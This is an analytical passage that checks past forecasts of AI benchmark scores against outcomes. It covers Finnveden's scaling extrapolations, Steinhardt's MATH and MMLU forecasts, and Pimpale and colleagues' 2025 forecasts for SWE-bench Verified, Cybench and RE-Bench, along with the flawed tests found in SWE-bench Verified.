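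In April 2022 Google published results for PaLM, which used about eight times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden added them to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) without changing the sigmoids he had fitted to GPT-3. In May 2023 he made a similar check with GPT-4.

| Result | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the curve | SuperGLUE (language understanding) | ARC |
| On the curve | Common sense, reading comprehension | HellaSwag |
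| Below the curve | Text completion, Winograd, question answering | WinoGrande, DROP (reading with arithmetic) |
| Average | On the curve | On the curve |

The PaLM check is the cleaner of the two, but it is still a conditional prediction because Finnveden estimated PaLM's loss from its actual size and training text. He judged the fit from the graph instead of calculating errors in points. He also doubted that an average score on the curve was a full success. PaLM came out two years after GPT-3, and Google claimed to have improved its methods, so he thought the model should have scored above a curve based only on scale. He considered the result closer to a slight underperformance.

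By 2023 Finnveden had replaced the formulas from Kaplan and colleagues with newer ones from Hoffmann's group and refitted the sigmoids to include PaLM, so GPT-4's scores tested the updated forecast rather than the original. GPT-4's compute, by an outside estimate, was 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's but only eight times PaLM's. Each check therefore reached about 0.9 orders of magnitude beyond the largest model in the fit, well within the two orders of magnitude over which predictions of average scores held up in tests on single model families. OpenAI had also published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, and models were already close to the maximum on some of them.

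Finnveden added PaLM 2 at the same time, but its training compute was uncertain. He relied on a press leak for the model's size and training data, and considered anything from 3.9 × 10²⁴ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP plausible. PaLM 2's average score was slightly above the curve if its compute was at the low end of that range, and slightly below if it was at the high end.

These checks can't settle the forecast about near-perfect scores, because GPT-4 was still far short of 1,000 times GPT-3's compute.

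### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group commissioned forecasts from people, rather than from a fitted curve, through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any model would reach on each benchmark. *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports the results for the first deadline, 30 June 2022. On MATH, where the record was 6.9% at the time of the forecast, they had predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecast distributions.

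The error of nearly 38 points on MATH came from a single model, Minerva, which Google released on the day of the deadline. Minerva was a version of PaLM with further training on mathematical text. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the record would have been about 7% and the forecast slightly too high. But the error is hard to explain by timing alone. Steinhardt had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety, to predict the record for 2026, and they gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

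Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 30 June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), after an hour's discussion with his research group. He explained his reasoning in enough detail for readers to score the trend and his judgment separately.

MATH scores rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022, which he treated as a trend of 2.9 points a month. (The dates give about 2.7.) For MMLU he used 1.2 points a month. He then predicted that progress would slow to 60% of the old rate on MATH and 75% on MMLU, because scores on other benchmarks had often jumped early and then leveled off.

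Separately, he listed possible improvements to Minerva. Choosing better among its many attempted answers might add 8 points on MATH, and more training data about 5. He expected little from scale, with about 4 points from a better balance of parameters and training text and a couple more from a larger model. He guessed that all the improvements together would add 21 points.

The table compares these methods with the outcomes. The sigmoids and the MMLU trend figures are calculated from the records he listed. Each sigmoid uses release date as its input and passes through only two of those records.

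| Method | MATH (%) | Error (points) | MMLU (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3 | −19.3 | 67.5 | −18.9 |
| Old rate continues | 85.1 | +15.5 | 81.9 | −4.5 |
| Sigmoid through two records | 88.0 | +18.4 | 81.1 | −5.3 |
| Old rate, slowed by judgment | 71 | +1.4 | 78.3 | −8.1 |
| List of improvements | 71 | +1.4 | 79.2 | −7.2 |
| Steinhardt's final median | 73 | +3.4 | 82 | −4.4 |
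| Hypermind's median | 64.1 | −5.5 | 72.5 | −13.9 |
| Actual | 69.6 | | 86.4 | |

Extrapolation alone predicted MATH scores poorly. The sigmoid was less accurate than the straight line because half of its data was Minerva's sudden jump, so the fitted curve continued at that unusual pace. Adjusting the forecast by judgment removed almost all of that error. On MMLU, assuming slower progress than the trend made the forecast less accurate.

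Another judgment brought the MMLU forecast close to the actual score. Minerva beat the record holder, DeepMind's Chinchilla, by about 20 points on science and math subjects, which make up a third of the test. Steinhardt reasoned that a model with the strengths of both would already score 74.2%. Starting the slowed trend there instead of at 67.5% gives a forecast of 85%, less than 2 points below the actual score. This adjustment depended on scores for individual subjects, so fitting a curve to the overall scores couldn't have produced it.

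His final medians were off by 3 to 4 points, much closer than a forecast of no change would have been, and both results were well inside his stated ranges. But the MATH range was wide. He gave a 10% chance to a score below 55% and a 10% chance to one above 90%. The MATH error also depended on which scores the rules allowed. The score that counted came from a fine-tuned GPT-4. A method for choosing among its answers scored about 10 points higher, but its training had used data that the rules didn't allow. If that score had counted, his median would have been 6 or 7 points too low instead of 3 points too high.

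### The 2025 forecasts for AI agents

Pimpale and colleagues forecast January 2026 scores on three tests of AI agents: SWE-bench Verified, RE-Bench and Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions). They predicted Elo from release date, then scores from Elo. This method came second in their backtest, but it also works for closed models.

The paper makes two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower one assumes that every model runs in the same simple program, which provides a command line, Python and a file editor and stops after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The higher one adds results from public leaderboards, where developers had built more elaborate programs, often with benchmark-specific instructions and more computation per problem.

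A simplified refit of the published data reproduces the lower SWE-bench forecast of 54%. Of the 14 models with both an Elo rating and a score, seven each had the highest Elo in the set when released, from GPT-3.5 at 1106 to o1 at 1335. A line fitted to those seven rises by about 77 points a year and reaches 1400 in January 2026. A sigmoid fitted to all 14 models converts an Elo of 1400 into a score of 54%.

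The forecast went far beyond the data, since the best of the 14 models scored only 34%. Elo also predicted skill at repairing software only roughly. GPT-4o mini and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same Elo rating (1274 and 1268) but scored 8% and 27%.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people about a year earlier.

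| Benchmark | Forecast, simple program | Forecast, best program | Survey median | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The best scores are comparable only with the forecasts for the best program. The forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. (The paper's introduction gives the SWE-bench Verified forecast as 85% instead of 87%, which would make it 4 points too high.) The RMSE across the two benchmarks was 12 points, compared with 9.5 for the same route in the backtest. That seems reasonable for a forecast 11 months ahead, although two benchmarks are too few to establish a typical error.

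Testing the lower forecast of 54% on SWE-bench Verified would require running the models of January 2026 in the original program, with the same limits on messages and tokens. The record scores can't show whether that forecast was too high or too low, so the 27-point difference between 54% and 80.9% is not a forecast error.

A forecast of no change would have done much worse on Cybench, where the best score at the time of the survey was 35%. The comparison is closer on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had already announced a score of 71.7% for o3 in December 2024, so a forecast that repeated it would have been off by 9 points.

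The errors look smaller when measured in months. The higher SWE-bench forecast rises from 87% in January 2026 to 90% around March. At that pace, it would have passed 80.9% three or four months before the end of 2025. The Cybench forecast reaches 90% in December 2026, so it would have reached 82% around July, about six months later than the models did.

Cybench scores probably rose faster than forecast partly because few people had yet tried to build good programs for it, as Pimpale and colleagues noticed. Their two Cybench forecasts were only 11 points apart, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified, so the higher one allowed for little improvement from later effort.

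Survey respondents made nearly the same errors as the curve, forecasting 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they would suggest dangerous skills and invite scrutiny. Others had not extrapolated the trend. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the actual score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

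### RE-Bench and the predicted dates

On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the starting code and 1 is the level set by human experts. The forecast was 0.73, far below the result of 1.13, but it relied on scores that METR had obtained without much effort to improve the agents. In those data, the better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.51, while Epoch AI lists 0.61 as that model's record at the end of 2024. Also, the 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks. The tasks' maximum scores range from 1.25 to 2.53, so leaving out two could move the average in either direction.

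Pimpale and colleagues also predicted when scores would reach certain levels.

| Level | Program | Central date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Best | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | Simple | January 2028 | |
| 90% on Cybench | Best | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| 90% on Cybench | Simple | June 2027 | |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench | METR's | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

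The best SWE-bench score at the end of 2025 rules out the first three months of that interval, but it doesn't show whether the forecast of March 2026 was right. On RE-Bench, Gemini 3 Pro passed 1.0 about a year before the central date, if a result on five tasks counts. That is inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

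### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the 6-point error on SWE-bench Verified. A program grades each repair by running tests, and a badly written test can reject a working repair. Epoch AI doubted that such tests had kept scores near 80%, because separate analyses suggested that only 5% to 10% of the problems had errors.

In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

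In practice the limit is less strict. The models that Epoch AI had run had solved 87% of the problems between them, so some must have passed some of the flawed tests. A test may reject one correct repair and accept another. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which could help a model reproduce the particular repair that a test accepts. Still, to score 87%, a single model would have needed to solve as many problems as all of those models had solved between them.

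Flawed tests lower the scores and leaked problems raise them, so their net effect on the 80.9% is unclear. But the forecast assumed a ceiling of 100%, which probably explains some of its 6-point error.

### When a forecast is right for the wrong reasons

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because their method leaves out models' growing use of computation while answering. The Cybench result fits that warning, but the SWE-bench result doesn't. Perhaps the best SWE-bench programs of 2024 already used extra computation, so the higher curve included some of its benefit. Alternatively, reasoning may have raised the scores by more than the curve allowed for, while the flawed tests lowered them. In that case the forecast came close because the two errors partly canceled.

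Even the lower forecast includes some of the benefit of reasoning as of late 2024, since two of the 14 models in its SWE-bench fit are o1-mini and o1. Because o1 has the highest Elo, it strongly influences both steps. The fit doesn't include the later growth in the use of reasoning.

Errors in the two steps can also cancel out. In the simplified refit, an Elo of 1400 gives 54% and an Elo of 1450 gives 69%. Suppose the best model of January 2026 had an Elo of 1450 but scored 54% in the simple program. The published forecast would be exactly right, although the first step was 50 Elo points too low and the second step 15 percentage points too high. Checking a current leaderboard wouldn't reveal these errors, because the forecast Elo of 1400 is relative to the models of early 2025.

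A correct forecast would also provide little evidence about the role of training compute, because compute isn't one of the forecast's inputs. Developers could reach 87% on schedule either by training much larger models or by spending the same money on reinforcement learning and longer answers.
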